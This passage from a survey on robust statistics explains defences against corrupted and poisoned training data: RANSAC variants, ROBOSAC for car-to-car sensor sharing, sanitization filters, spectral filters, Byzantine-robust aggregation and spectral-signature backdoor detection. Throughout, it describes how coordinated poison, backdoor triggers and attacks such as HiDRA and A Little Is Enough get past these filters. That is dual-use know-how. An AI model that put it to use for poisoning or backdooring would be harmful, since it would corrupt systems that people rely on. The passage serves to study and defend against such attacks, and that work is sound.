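Real data also contain noise, so honest points rarely lie exactly on a subspace. Chen, Ma and Fattahi (2025), in *RANSAC Revisited*, study strong contamination of data that already contain random noise. In one experiment, they placed the honest points on a ten-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space and the false points on a separate two-dimensional one. Most of the established methods they tried failed quickly as the share of corrupted points rose, while classic RANSAC held up well. However, classic RANSAC failed when told to look for eleven dimensions instead of ten, became much less accurate with noise, and took a thousand times as long to run when the true dimension went from ten to forty.

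Their replacement, RANSAC+, has two stages. The first draws two points, takes the subspace they span, and measures the median distance of the other points from it. If this distance is too large, it doubles the sample size and tries again. Since more than half of the points are honest, the median becomes small once the sample covers the honest subspace. The resulting subspace is too large, with up to 1.91 times the true dimension in their tests, but it is far smaller than the original space. The second stage draws many samples within this subspace and looks for one that varies very little outside a few directions, as an entirely honest sample would. The number of those directions gives the true dimension.

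Running time still grows exponentially with the dimension of the honest subspace, but the exponential part no longer multiplies the number of points or the dimension of the original space. The detailed theorem for the first stage requires the following:

- The corruption share is at most 10 percent.
- The noise is small compared with the spread of the honest data in their least variable direction.
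- In every direction within the subspace, an honest point has at least a three-quarters chance of lying clearly away from zero.

The algorithm also needs an estimate of the noise level, and its second stage needs the share of corrupted points as an input. Chen and colleagues compared RANSAC+ with classic RANSAC at 20 percent corruption, twice what the detailed theorem covers, and RANSAC+ still did well. But they placed the false points in one fixed way, so the experiments are weak evidence about what a determined adversary could do at that level.

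### ROBOSAC: checking messages from other cars

The same idea can protect a trained model from manipulated inputs while it is in use. In collaborative perception, self-driving cars send each other processed sensor data so that each can detect objects that its own sensors miss. A malicious car can add small changes to its message that cause the receiving car to see vehicles that don't exist or miss ones that do. In 2023 Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Among Us*, proposed ROBOSAC as a defence:

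1. The car detects objects using only its own sensors.
2. It picks a random group of teammates and detects objects again using their messages as well as its own data.
3. If the two sets of detected objects are similar enough, it accepts the second. Otherwise it draws another group.
4. If no group passes within a fixed number of tries, it uses only its own view.

RANSAC keeps the model with the most support. ROBOSAC instead compares each group with a trusted reference, the car's own view, so it can work without an honest majority. With four attackers among five teammates, it found the honest one in 4.7 tries on average.

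Li and colleagues calculate the number of tries with RANSAC's formula, where *w* is the share of honest teammates and *s* is the number of teammates wanted. A larger *s* gives a better view of the road but makes a clean group harder to find. They aimed for a 99 percent chance of success and tested the formula on 100 frames of simulated traffic, with one car and five teammates:

| Attackers | Teammates wanted | Tries allowed by the formula | Average tries used | Success within the limit | Success expected from exact counting |
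|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.9 | 89% | 87% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 10.4 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 8.3 | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 4.7 | 100% | 99% |

Two rows fall well short of 99 percent, probably because the formula treats each pick as independent. That approximation is good for 100 points but poor for five teammates. With one attacker, only one of the five possible groups of four is clean, so the chance of picking it is 20 percent, but the formula gives 41 percent. The last column corrects for this and comes close to the measured results. Reaching 99 percent would take 21 tries in the second row and 44 in the third, but Li and colleagues estimate that a car has time for only seven per frame.

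ROBOSAC works well against standard attacks when it has enough tries. Li and colleagues measured average precision, a detection score out of 100. With one attacker and no defence, the car scored 39.7, compared with 63.5 using only its own sensors. When ROBOSAC looked for three honest teammates in up to seven tries, the score rose to 77.3, close to the 78.0 from three honest teammates with no attack. ROBOSAC also worked against two different kinds of attack, scoring 77.9 and 74.5, while a detector trained to resist the first scored 75.6 and 43.2.

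*CP-Guard* (2024) objects that ROBOSAC needs to know the share of attackers in advance. This is only partly fair, because Li and colleagues include a way to estimate it. The car first tests all its teammates together, then smaller and smaller groups until one passes. In their tests, the estimates were within 0.02 of the true share. But the method assumes the share stays the same, and attackers may send false messages only some of the time.

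A more serious weakness is that ROBOSAC checks only for large disagreements with the car's own view. Li and colleagues warned that future attacks might be subtle enough to pass this check, though they knew of none at the time. In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such an attack, which keeps its effects small and concentrates them in areas that the car sees poorly. Collaboration is supposed to add objects in those areas, so the car can't easily tell a false addition from a useful one.

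In their tests, ROBOSAC scored 73.3 under a standard attack and 68.1 under the new one. Its score fell to 60.1 when they increased the number of attackers and the share of malicious messages in the new attack. That was far better than having no defence (35.6), but worse than a car that ignored its teammates (64.1). They didn't report ROBOSAC's score for standard attacks at the higher intensity, so some of the last drop may be due to the extra malicious messages.

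It is unclear how dangerous this would be on the road. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) points out that attacks in blind spots mostly affect distant objects, which limits the harm. But it also finds that checks of this kind can miss small changes to nearby objects. One such change altered only about 50 of 140,000 locations in the shared data. One later defence has cars exchange maps of free and occupied space, but *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) notes that these maps also reveal which areas the group can't see, which can help an attacker.

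The car's own view may not be trustworthy either, since an attacker can interfere with its laser sensors from outside. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each group's result with the last accepted frame. In its tests, honest results from consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8, while results under attack rarely exceeded 0.3. The method needed 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and had higher detection scores. However, it assumes that the first frame is entirely correct. If an attack is already under way when the system starts, the car will judge later messages against a corrupted frame.

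## Why do filters that catch errors miss deliberate poison?

Filters for training data usually learn what is normal from the same data they are supposed to clean, so poisoned examples can influence what they treat as normal.

An early example of data sanitization, the removal of suspect examples before training, dates from 2008. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, worked on detectors that learn what ordinary network traffic looks like and raise an alert about anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as ordinary and misses it from then on. They proposed a vote:

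1. Split a long recording of traffic into short slices. They cut 300 hours into slices of three hours.
2. Train a small model on each slice alone, which gives 100 models.
3. Have every model label each packet in another 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal.
4. Discard a packet if the share of models that label it abnormal exceeds a threshold, and train the final detector on the remaining packets.

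This relies on the assumption that, in a long enough recording, any one attack appears only in short, confined stretches. For example, a computer worm's traffic dies down after administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. An attack that lasts for a few slices can corrupt only the models trained on those slices, and the other models outvote them. If the threshold is 35 percent and each model accepts only attacks that occurred in its own slice, an attack has to appear in at least 65 of the 100 slices to survive the vote. In Brodley and Friedl's procedure, by contrast, planted examples can reach every classifier.

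The method worked well on the attacks already present in traffic from three servers. One of the two detectors missed every attack packet without sanitization but caught them all with it, and raised false alarms on at most 0.34 percent of packets. The other detector improved less. On one server, for example, the share of attack packets it caught rose from 40 to 61 percent.

Cretu and colleagues then violated their own assumption by inserting one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used for the final model. Detection fell from 100 percent to 29, 38 and 36 percent on the three servers. The false-alarm rate hardly changed, so an operator watching it would not have noticed a problem. As a remedy, they proposed that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would find it harder to target all the organisations at once.

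### Outliers that hide one another

The nine ratings from earlier show how poison can distort a filter. Suppose a filter discards any rating more than two standard deviations from the mean. If an adversary replaces the lowest rating with 1,000, the mean rises to 118 and the standard deviation to 331. The false rating is 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, so the filter discards it.

If the adversary replaces the two lowest ratings with 1,000 each, the mean rises to 228 and the standard deviation to 438. Each false rating is then only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the filter keeps both. The filter would also keep two ratings of a million, because the mean and standard deviation would grow with them.

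Masking occurs when outliers hide one another by distorting the statistics used to find them. If a share *p* of a large dataset sits at one very distant spot, those points lie about √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations from the mean. A filter with a cut-off of three standard deviations would catch them at 3 percent, when they are 5.7 standard deviations away, but misses them once *p* reaches 10 percent.

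Measuring distances from the median would expose both false ratings in the example, but the problem would still be circular. A filter needs an accurate description of the clean data to recognise poison, and it must remove the poison to get that description. More complex filters learn more from the data than a mean and a standard deviation, which gives an attacker more to distort.

### Five detectors against 3 percent poison

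*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common detectors against attacks designed to evade them. The attacker could add points equal to at most 3 percent of the clean data. The defender ran one detector on the combined data, discarded the most suspicious 5 percent of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The filters therefore discarded more points in total than the attacker had added.

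| Detector | Points it discards | Why coordinated points can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Those far from the average of their class | The permitted distance must be wide enough for honest points, which leaves room for harmful ones |
| Slab | Those far from their class centre along the line joining the two centres | It ignores every other direction |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model also learns from the poison, and has more reason to fit a group of similar points than a single one |
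| Singular-value | Those far outside the few directions that account for most of the data | A concentrated group can influence which directions the detector picks |
| Nearest-neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned points can be one another's neighbours |

The nearest-neighbour detector is the clearest example. It flags isolated points, and scattered errors are often isolated. But a small, tight group of poisoned points passes however far it lies from the rest of the data, because each point has close neighbours. The loss and singular-value detectors are also vulnerable to such groups.

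The two detectors based on class centres are harder to distort, since 3 percent of the data can't move a centre far once the filter has removed the most distant points. The attacker has to keep the poison within the region the filter permits, but that region is large when the data has many dimensions. The earlier example of planted points that shift the average without being unusually far out had only 100 dimensions, while the datasets here had up to 89,527.

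Koh and colleagues prove that, for this kind of classifier, putting all the poison in two places doesn't weaken an attack. Any model that an attacker can produce with many different points, they can also produce with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the filter's permitted region is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't solve the problem, because the copies can differ slightly.

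They tested the attacks on four datasets. For each dataset, the last column gives the lowest test error that any of the five filters allowed under the strongest attack.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
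| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |

On the Enron data, 3 percent is about 124 messages, and 1 percent was enough to raise the error to 13 percent. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried evaded the filters, but most took no account of defences. A filter's success against such attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

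The detector that limited distance from the class centre was essential, because without it a few very distant points could change the classifier by any amount. The slab and loss detectors each reduced the damage by a few percentage points on some datasets. The attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and singular-value detectors.

Much of the damage was also avoidable in principle. Koh and colleagues note that if a learner could directly minimise its number of mistakes, a small share of poison could add only about that share to its error, at least on the training data. That would be about 3 percentage points here, close to Kearns and Li's limit, but the error on Enron rose by 21. Directly minimising mistakes is computationally hard, so practical classifiers minimise a smoother measure of loss. This measure has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted points can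 have a large influence. Spectral filters, covered in the next section, are one attempt to close this gap.

These experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and how the defender would train the classifier. When the defender used a different training algorithm or measure of loss than the attacker expected, the loss detector reduced the damage significantly, but the other four detectors did not. The filters were also fully automatic. A person might have noticed the poisoned e-mails, because each was only a list of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

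### Low loss and stronger regularization

Even after training, poison may not be among the examples that the model fits worst, because the model has adapted to it. Koh and colleagues compared two versions of an attack on the Enron data. The older version favoured points that the current model fitted badly, and achieved an error of only 10 percent against the loss detector. The newer version used only points that would fit the wrong model it was designed to produce, and achieved about 24 percent.

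If the classifier ends up close to that wrong model, the poisoned examples fit it. The high-loss examples then include the unpoisoned messages that it misclassifies, so a filter that discards high-loss examples may remove the evidence that could correct the classifier.

Regularization penalises large weights, which limits how much any single example can influence the classifier. Koh and colleagues kept the poison the same and varied the strength of this penalty over a hundredfold range. With the filter based on distance to the class centre in place, stronger regularization generally increased the test error. At the weakest setting, one attack produced an error below 10 percent, but another still produced 22 percent.

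Their explanation is that a heavily regularized classifier is less able to fit both a small group of poisoned points and the honest data, and when it can't fit both, it loses some accuracy on the honest data. This also suggests that the attacks weren't exploiting overfitting, where a model follows the quirks of individual examples too closely, since regularization should then have helped. The overall effect of regularization is less clear when the defender uses the loss detector, because stronger regularization sometimes helped that detector catch more of the poison.

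### Images that pass as normal

The poisoned points in these experiments could have obviously wrong labels. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a less conspicuous attack on neural networks. The attacker makes small changes to some training images, leaving their labels correct, so that the trained network will misclassify one particular image. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, altering 1 percent of the training images succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

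They also tested whether an outlier filter could find the altered images. In this test they altered 4 percent of the training set, or 2,000 images, all from one class of 5,000. The filter discarded the most unusual images in that class, with these results on average over six runs:

| Share of the class discarded | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned images removed by random deletion |
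|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 252 | 200 |
| 20% | 467 | 533 | 400 |

The filter did only slightly better than chance. After it discarded a fifth of the class, 1,533 poisoned images remained, and their share of the class had fallen only from 40 to 38 percent. The attack had often succeeded with just 500 altered images, so the remaining ones would probably have been enough.

Geiping and colleagues found that, in the network's learned feature space, poisoned images lay about as far from the centre of their class as clean ones. A stricter cut-off would therefore remove clean and poisoned images in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the class. A later section covers whether poison must, in principle, be an outlier.

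### Ensembles that trust small losses

Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and to memorise exceptions later. Several methods for cleaning labels use this tendency by treating examples with a small loss early in training as correct. But a network may already have memorised some of the wrong labels by then. Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, try to catch these with an ensemble:

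1. Train a network on all the data for a short period.
2. Obtain several variants of it, typically five. These can be separately trained networks, the same network with random parts switched off, or versions from the last few rounds of training.
3. Have each variant nominate the examples that it fits best. If an estimated 20 percent of the labels are wrong, each nominates 80 percent of the examples.
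4. Continue training only on the examples that every variant has nominated.

This rule is stricter than either of Brodley and Friedl's because it discards an example if even one variant fails to nominate it. The idea is that a small change to the network will raise the loss on a memorised label, while the loss on a label that follows a general pattern will stay small.

The filter worked very well on ordinary errors. With 60 percent of CIFAR-10's labels randomly changed to other classes, standard training ended at 42 percent accuracy and the best version of the filter at 80 percent. The filter also worked on errors that followed a rule, raising accuracy from 58 to 86 percent when Lee and Chung changed 40 percent of the labels to the next class in a fixed order. In that test, however, correct labels still outnumbered false ones by 60 to 40 for each kind of image.

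The method assumes that wrongly labelled examples are "little correlated with other training examples", so the network can fit them only by memorising each one. Coordinated poison breaks this assumption. If a few hundred images share a backdoor trigger and a false label, the network can learn the connection between them, just as it learns that wheels indicate a car. The poisoned examples would then have small losses in every variant, and the filter would keep them.

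This is a prediction based on how the filter works, and Lee and Chung were not trying to stop poisoning. They tested the two kinds of label error above, images from unrelated datasets, and plausible mistakes on ambiguous images. The strict rule could also increase the share of poison in the remaining data by discarding legitimate but unusual examples, as Brodley and Friedl's filter did with most of the fire days.

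### Calculating the worst damage in advance

Filters can still offer some protection despite these failures. A defender can sometimes calculate the most damage any attack could do after passing a filter. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang did this in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), which Koh and colleagues describe and build on.

For any classifier θ, let *L*(θ) be its average loss on the clean data and *W*(θ) the largest loss that it could have on any point the filter would accept. Let ε be the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. Leaving out regularization, the bound follows in three steps:

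1. Training chooses the classifier with the smallest total of clean loss plus ε times the average loss on the poison.
2. For any classifier θ, this total is at most *L*(θ) + ε*W*(θ), because no accepted point can have a loss above *W*(θ).
3. The trained classifier's total is therefore no larger than the smallest possible value of *L*(θ) + ε*W*(θ). Since losses are never negative, its loss on the clean data alone can't be larger either.

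Suppose some classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any point that passes the filter. With 3 percent poison, the bound is at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. Each mistake has a loss of at least 1 under the measure used here, so the trained classifier gets at most 8 percent of the clean examples wrong. This holds for every attack that passes the filter.

If the filter accepted points with a loss of up to 20, and no other classifier gave a lower total, the bound would be 0.62. That would not be useful, since a coin toss is wrong only half the time. The bound is therefore informative when some classifier fits the clean data well and the filter excludes the points on which that classifier would have a very high loss.

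The distance and slab filters together guaranteed that a small share of poison could do little harm on the handwritten digits, whose two classes are easy to separate. The guarantee was weaker for the dogs and fish, and the filters could not guarantee protection for Enron or IMDB. A high bound on the possible damage doesn't prove that a damaging attack exists, but Koh and colleagues published damaging attacks on both of those datasets the following year.

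The calculation requires several conditions:

- The poison must not change what the filter accepts. This is roughly true at 3 percent but not at 30 percent. At that level, the 2017 attack on the digits moved the class centres enough to make the slab filter ineffective, and raised the test error by 39 percentage points.
- The filter must not remove so many honest points that the remaining data give a different picture.
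- Training must find the classifier with the lowest total loss. Linear classifiers can do this, but neural networks offer no such assurance.
- Loss on the clean training data must be a good guide to loss on new data.

The bound also applies to average loss, so even a very low value doesn't rule out an attack on a single input. An attack like the one in *Witches' Brew* needs to cause only one mistake, which would add 0.01 percentage points to the error on a test set of 10,000 images.

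## Can a filter be built to withstand the worst case?

Most of the filters in the previous section check points one at a time, so poisoned points can do a lot of damage undetected when the data has many dimensions. In the earlier example, planted points moved the mean without standing out in data with 100 coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, each again following a standard bell curve around zero, clean points typically lie √10,000 = 100 units from the centre, and almost all lie between 97 and 103. An adversary who places 5 percent of the data exactly 100 units out in one direction moves the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5 units.

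A stricter distance limit wouldn't help, because any limit that excluded the planted points would also exclude about half of the honest ones. Measuring the distances between points doesn't expose them either, because a planted point lies about 141 units from a typical honest point, which is also the usual distance between two honest points. The planted points do lie close to one another, but that only makes a nearest-neighbour filter more likely to keep them.

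Along the adversary's chosen direction, however, the planted points are obvious. Honest points rarely lie more than 4 units from zero in that direction, while the planted ones lie at 100. The variance rises from 1 to about 476:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² ≈ 476

A filter that looked in this direction could remove every planted point. The difficulty is finding the direction.

### Medians in many dimensions

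The median does well on a single list of numbers, and there are several ways to extend it to more dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that two of the simplest extensions can have errors of order ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is no better than the mean in the example.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The adversary can place the planted points 1 unit out in each of the 10,000 coordinates, which still puts them 100 units from the centre. At 5 percent corruption, the earlier formula for the median's shift gives 0.066 units per coordinate. The total shift is 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6 units, which is worse than the mean's shift of 5 units.

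The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. If every data point pulled on it with equal force, it would sit where the forces balance. The planted points, which are 5% of the data, all pull the same way. The honest points lie about 100 units away in every direction, so most of their pull cancels out. If the estimate moves *t* units from the centre, they pull it back with only about *t*/100 of their total force. The forces balance when 0.95 × *t*/100 = 0.05, which puts the estimate about 5.3 units off.

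Both rules have a breakdown point of one half, but with a million coordinates the same attack would shift the coordinate-wise median by 66 units.

The Tukey median avoids this growth by taking every direction into account at once. Along any one direction the data are a list of numbers, so at 5 percent corruption their median lies within 0.066 units of the true centre, ignoring random error. At least one point, the true centre itself, is therefore within 0.066 units of the median in every direction. Any other point that meets this condition is at most 0.13 units from the true centre, however many dimensions there are, because along the line joining the two points both lie within 0.066 units of the same median.

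Computing the Tukey median, however, is NP-hard in general, and the faster approximations lose accuracy as the dimension grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that uses a finite set of directions, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension *d*. For 10,000 dimensions, even 2^*d* has more than 3,000 digits.

### Looking for outliers that agree

Two groups found efficient alternatives in 2016. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grows slowly with the dimension. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) gives the first efficient methods whose error doesn't depend on the dimension. One of them is the spectral filter.

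The filter is designed to remove only the outliers that move the mean. If 10,000 planted points each lie 100 units from the centre in random directions, they largely cancel out, and their average is only about 1 unit from the centre. If they make up 5 percent of the data, they move the overall mean by about 0.05 units. It may be impossible to tell such points from honest ones, but they do little harm. To move the mean substantially, planted points have to lie in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

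The size of the increase is easy to estimate. If a share ε of the data moves the mean by a distance *s*, those points must on average lie *s*/ε out in that direction. They then add at least

ε × (*s*/ε)² = *s*²/ε

to the variance, approximately. At 5 percent corruption, moving the mean by 1 unit adds about 20. So if no direction has an unusually high variance, the mean must be close to the truth.

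This gives the following algorithm:

1. Discard points that lie much farther out than any honest point plausibly would.
2. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Use the matrix to find the direction in which the points vary most, called its top eigenvector.
4. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
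5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, remove points that lie too far out, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is a standard calculation, so nobody has to try the directions one by one. In the example, it finds the adversary's direction immediately, and a single round removes all the planted points.

The adversary could spread the points over ten perpendicular directions, with 0.5 percent of the data in each. The variance in each direction would then be about 51, and the filter might need ten rounds. But even before filtering, the mean would move by only 1.6 units instead of 5.

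### Why the filter removes more bad points than good

The filter inevitably discards some honest points, but it works because it discards more planted ones. How it does this depends on what we know about the honest data.

If the honest data follow a bell curve, only about 6 in 100,000 honest points lie more than 4 standard deviations from the mean along a given direction. If 500 in 100,000 lie that far out, nearly 99 percent of those 500 are planted, and the filter can remove all 500. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that whenever the variance is too high, more than two thirds of the points beyond some cut-off are planted. The filter therefore loses fewer than one honest point for every two planted points it removes. With 1,000 points, 50 of them planted, it discards fewer than 25 honest ones in total.

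If the honest data are known only to have limited variance, the filter has no bell curve to compare the extremes with. It then removes points at random, with probabilities proportional to their squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction. In the example, the corrupted mean is 5, so each planted point is 95 units away. The planted points account for 0.05 × 95² = 451 of the total variance of 476, or about 95 percent. Because they are the farthest from the mean, the filter removes all of them in the first round, while an average honest point has only a 0.3 percent chance of removal.

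The proof requires much less than 95 percent. If planted points account for at least half of the total squared distance among the points that might be removed, each round is expected to remove at least as many planted points as honest ones. Removal is random, so the filter can still fail, and the basic proof gives it a two-thirds chance of success. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a version that avoids this randomness by reducing the weight of distant points instead of removing them, but it is usually slower.

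### What the guarantees require

The proofs assume that the clean data are stable. For a corruption share ε and a tolerance δ, this means that after someone deletes any ε of the clean points, two things still hold in every direction:

- the mean of the remaining points is within δ of the true mean;
- their variance around the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

The condition covers deletions because under strong contamination the adversary can remove honest points, and the filter also removes some. For a bell curve, deleting the top 5 percent of the points in one direction moves the mean of the rest by about 0.11 standard deviations, so δ must be at least that large.

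If the clean data are stable (some versions of the proof require slightly more), the filter's error is of order δ. The table gives this error under three assumptions about the clean data, for 5 percent corruption and 10,000 dimensions, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about clean data | Order of the error | Error | Order of the sample size | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
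| Variance 1 in every direction, extremes as rare as in a bell curve | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | *d*/ε² | 4,000,000 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, limited fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | *d*/ε^(3/2) | 900,000 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.22σ | *d*/ε | 200,000 |

The fourth moment is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, which is large when extreme values are common. The weaker assumptions require fewer samples only because the accuracy they guarantee is lower.

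None of these errors grows with the dimension, and no method can reduce them by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions. If the data follow an exact bell curve, the Tukey median has a slightly smaller error, of order ε. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a result that a broad class of algorithms would take impractically long to improve at all on the filter's error under strong contamination.

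However, constants can make a large difference. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) found that a direct implementation of the 2016 filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its cut-offs were too conservative. They adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded 0.5 to 1.5 times the expected share of corrupted points. They also measured distances along the suspicious direction from the median instead of the corrupted mean.

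They then tested the filter on bell-shaped data with 10 percent corruption and between 100 and 400 dimensions. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median, a RANSAC-based method and a rule that removed distant points all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean points. The researchers drew the corrupted points from fixed distributions they had chosen, so the experiments didn't test an adversary who adapts to the filter. The evidence for that case is the proof, which doesn't cover every practical adjustment to the filter.

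The covariance matrix also takes up a lot of memory. It has 100 million entries with 10,000 dimensions, and would have 10^18 with a billion. Many filters also need a number of rounds proportional to the dimension. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that reads each point only once and uses memory roughly proportional to the dimension. But under the bounded-variance assumption it needs about *d*²/ε samples, which is 2 billion in the example instead of 200,000.

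### Hostile participants in distributed training

A robust average is especially useful when many parties train a model together. A central server sends the current model to the participants, which might be phones or hospitals. Each participant uses its own data to calculate an update, which is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates. Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine".

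Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one hostile participant can set the average of the updates to any value. They also consider choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, which withstands one hostile participant but not two. One can send an extreme update that drags the average far away, and the other can send a copy of that average, which then has the smallest total.

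Their solution is a rule called Krum. With *n* participants, up to *f* of them hostile, it works as follows:

1. For each update, find the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest total and discard the rest.

Krum ignores the most distant updates, so a single extreme one can't distort the choice. Krum's guarantee has three conditions. First, 2*f* + 2 must be less than *n*, so 20 participants can include at most eight hostile ones. Second, honest updates must be independent and come from the same distribution. Third, their random error must be small compared with the true gradient, the direction and size of the change that would improve the model fastest.

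The third condition is hard to meet. If 4 of 20 participants are hostile, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be at least about 9.5 times as long as the typical error of an honest update. As training approaches its best model, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the random error generally doesn't, so the condition eventually fails. Participants can reduce the error by using more data for each update, but halving it takes four times as much data.

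Krum also discards useful information, because it selects one update and ignores the other honest ones. If honest updates vary like the points in the 10,000-dimensional example, a single update is about 100 units off, while the average of 20 is about 22 units off. A variant called MultiKrum therefore averages several of the updates Krum ranks highest. Engineers often preferred MultiKrum for its results, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) provided one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

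The simpler alternatives are the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean for each parameter. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that hostile updates can do harm without being very different from honest ones, which early work on all these rules had assumed was impossible. In its attack, hostile participants coordinate small changes to many parameters and stay within the normal variation of honest updates, which they can estimate from their own data alone.

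Baruch and colleagues report an attack that evaded the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, which combined the first two and was then the leading defence. With 20 percent of participants hostile, it reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent. In other tests, the same share of hostile participants planted backdoors in classifiers for photographs and handwritten digits without reducing their accuracy.

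The dimension example helps explain why. At 20 percent corruption, the median can shift by 0.32 standard deviations. That shift is unremarkable in any one parameter, but over 10,000 parameters it adds up to 32 units. Krum will tend to choose the false update as the most central, because it is about 105 units from a typical honest update, while honest updates are about 141 units from each other.

In principle, a spectral filter can detect this. If a fifth of the updates share a 32-unit shift, they raise the variance in that direction to about 165. But the guarantees in the table assume many more data points than dimensions, and distributed training usually has far fewer participants than parameters. With 50 honest participants and 10,000 parameters, chance alone would produce a variance above 200 in some direction, so a high variance would not be clear evidence of an attack.

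### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) adapts the spectral filter to models with millions of parameters. Earlier implementations saved time by cutting each update into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each block separately, so the guarantee no longer covered the whole update. They also stopped filtering once the variance fell to a preset level, so an attacker could keep the variance just below it. The HiDRA attack exploits both weaknesses.

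RandEigen uses a random projection to compress each update into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. It finds the direction of greatest variance among these short lists and removes updates at random, with the most distant ones most likely to be removed. It stops when the greatest variance stops changing, so it doesn't need a threshold set in advance. It also stops if it has removed too many updates.

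These are the accuracies with a fifth of the participants using HiDRA:

| Task | No attack, plain average | HiDRA, plain average | HiDRA, older filter | HiDRA, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Images of clothing | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen took two or three seconds per training step on these tasks, while the older filter took more than half a minute. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. It worked until about a third of the participants were hostile, after which either accuracy collapsed or backdoors succeeded as often as they did without a defence.

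The theory guarantees much less than these results show. It covers corruption shares (ε) only up to 1/12, or about 8 percent, and bounds the expected error by √20 × (2/ε + 2) standard deviations, measured in the direction where honest updates vary most. At 5 percent corruption, the bound is 188 standard deviations, whereas the coordinate-wise median was off by only 6.6 units in the 10,000-dimensional example. The bound also rises as the corruption share falls, so it must be far from exact for small shares. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it hardly explains why RandEigen did so well.

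The experiments also leave a gap, because HiDRA's designers built it to beat the older filters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks might achieve their aim without biasing any single step by much. This is a concern for backdoors, which only need to change the model's behaviour on rare inputs.

### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Researchers had already tried the same idea against backdoors in ordinary training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) noticed that backdoored examples often leave a trace in a network's learned features, the internal numbers it computes for each input. Their method trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, it then finds the direction in which the features vary most, scores every example by how far it lies along that direction, and removes the examples with the highest scores. It then trains a new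 network on the remaining data.

In their tests, the method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. The network's error on inputs containing the trigger fell to within 1 percent of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method later worked on other kinds of data. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites work in which the method reliably found fixed and syntactic triggers in simple models of computer code.

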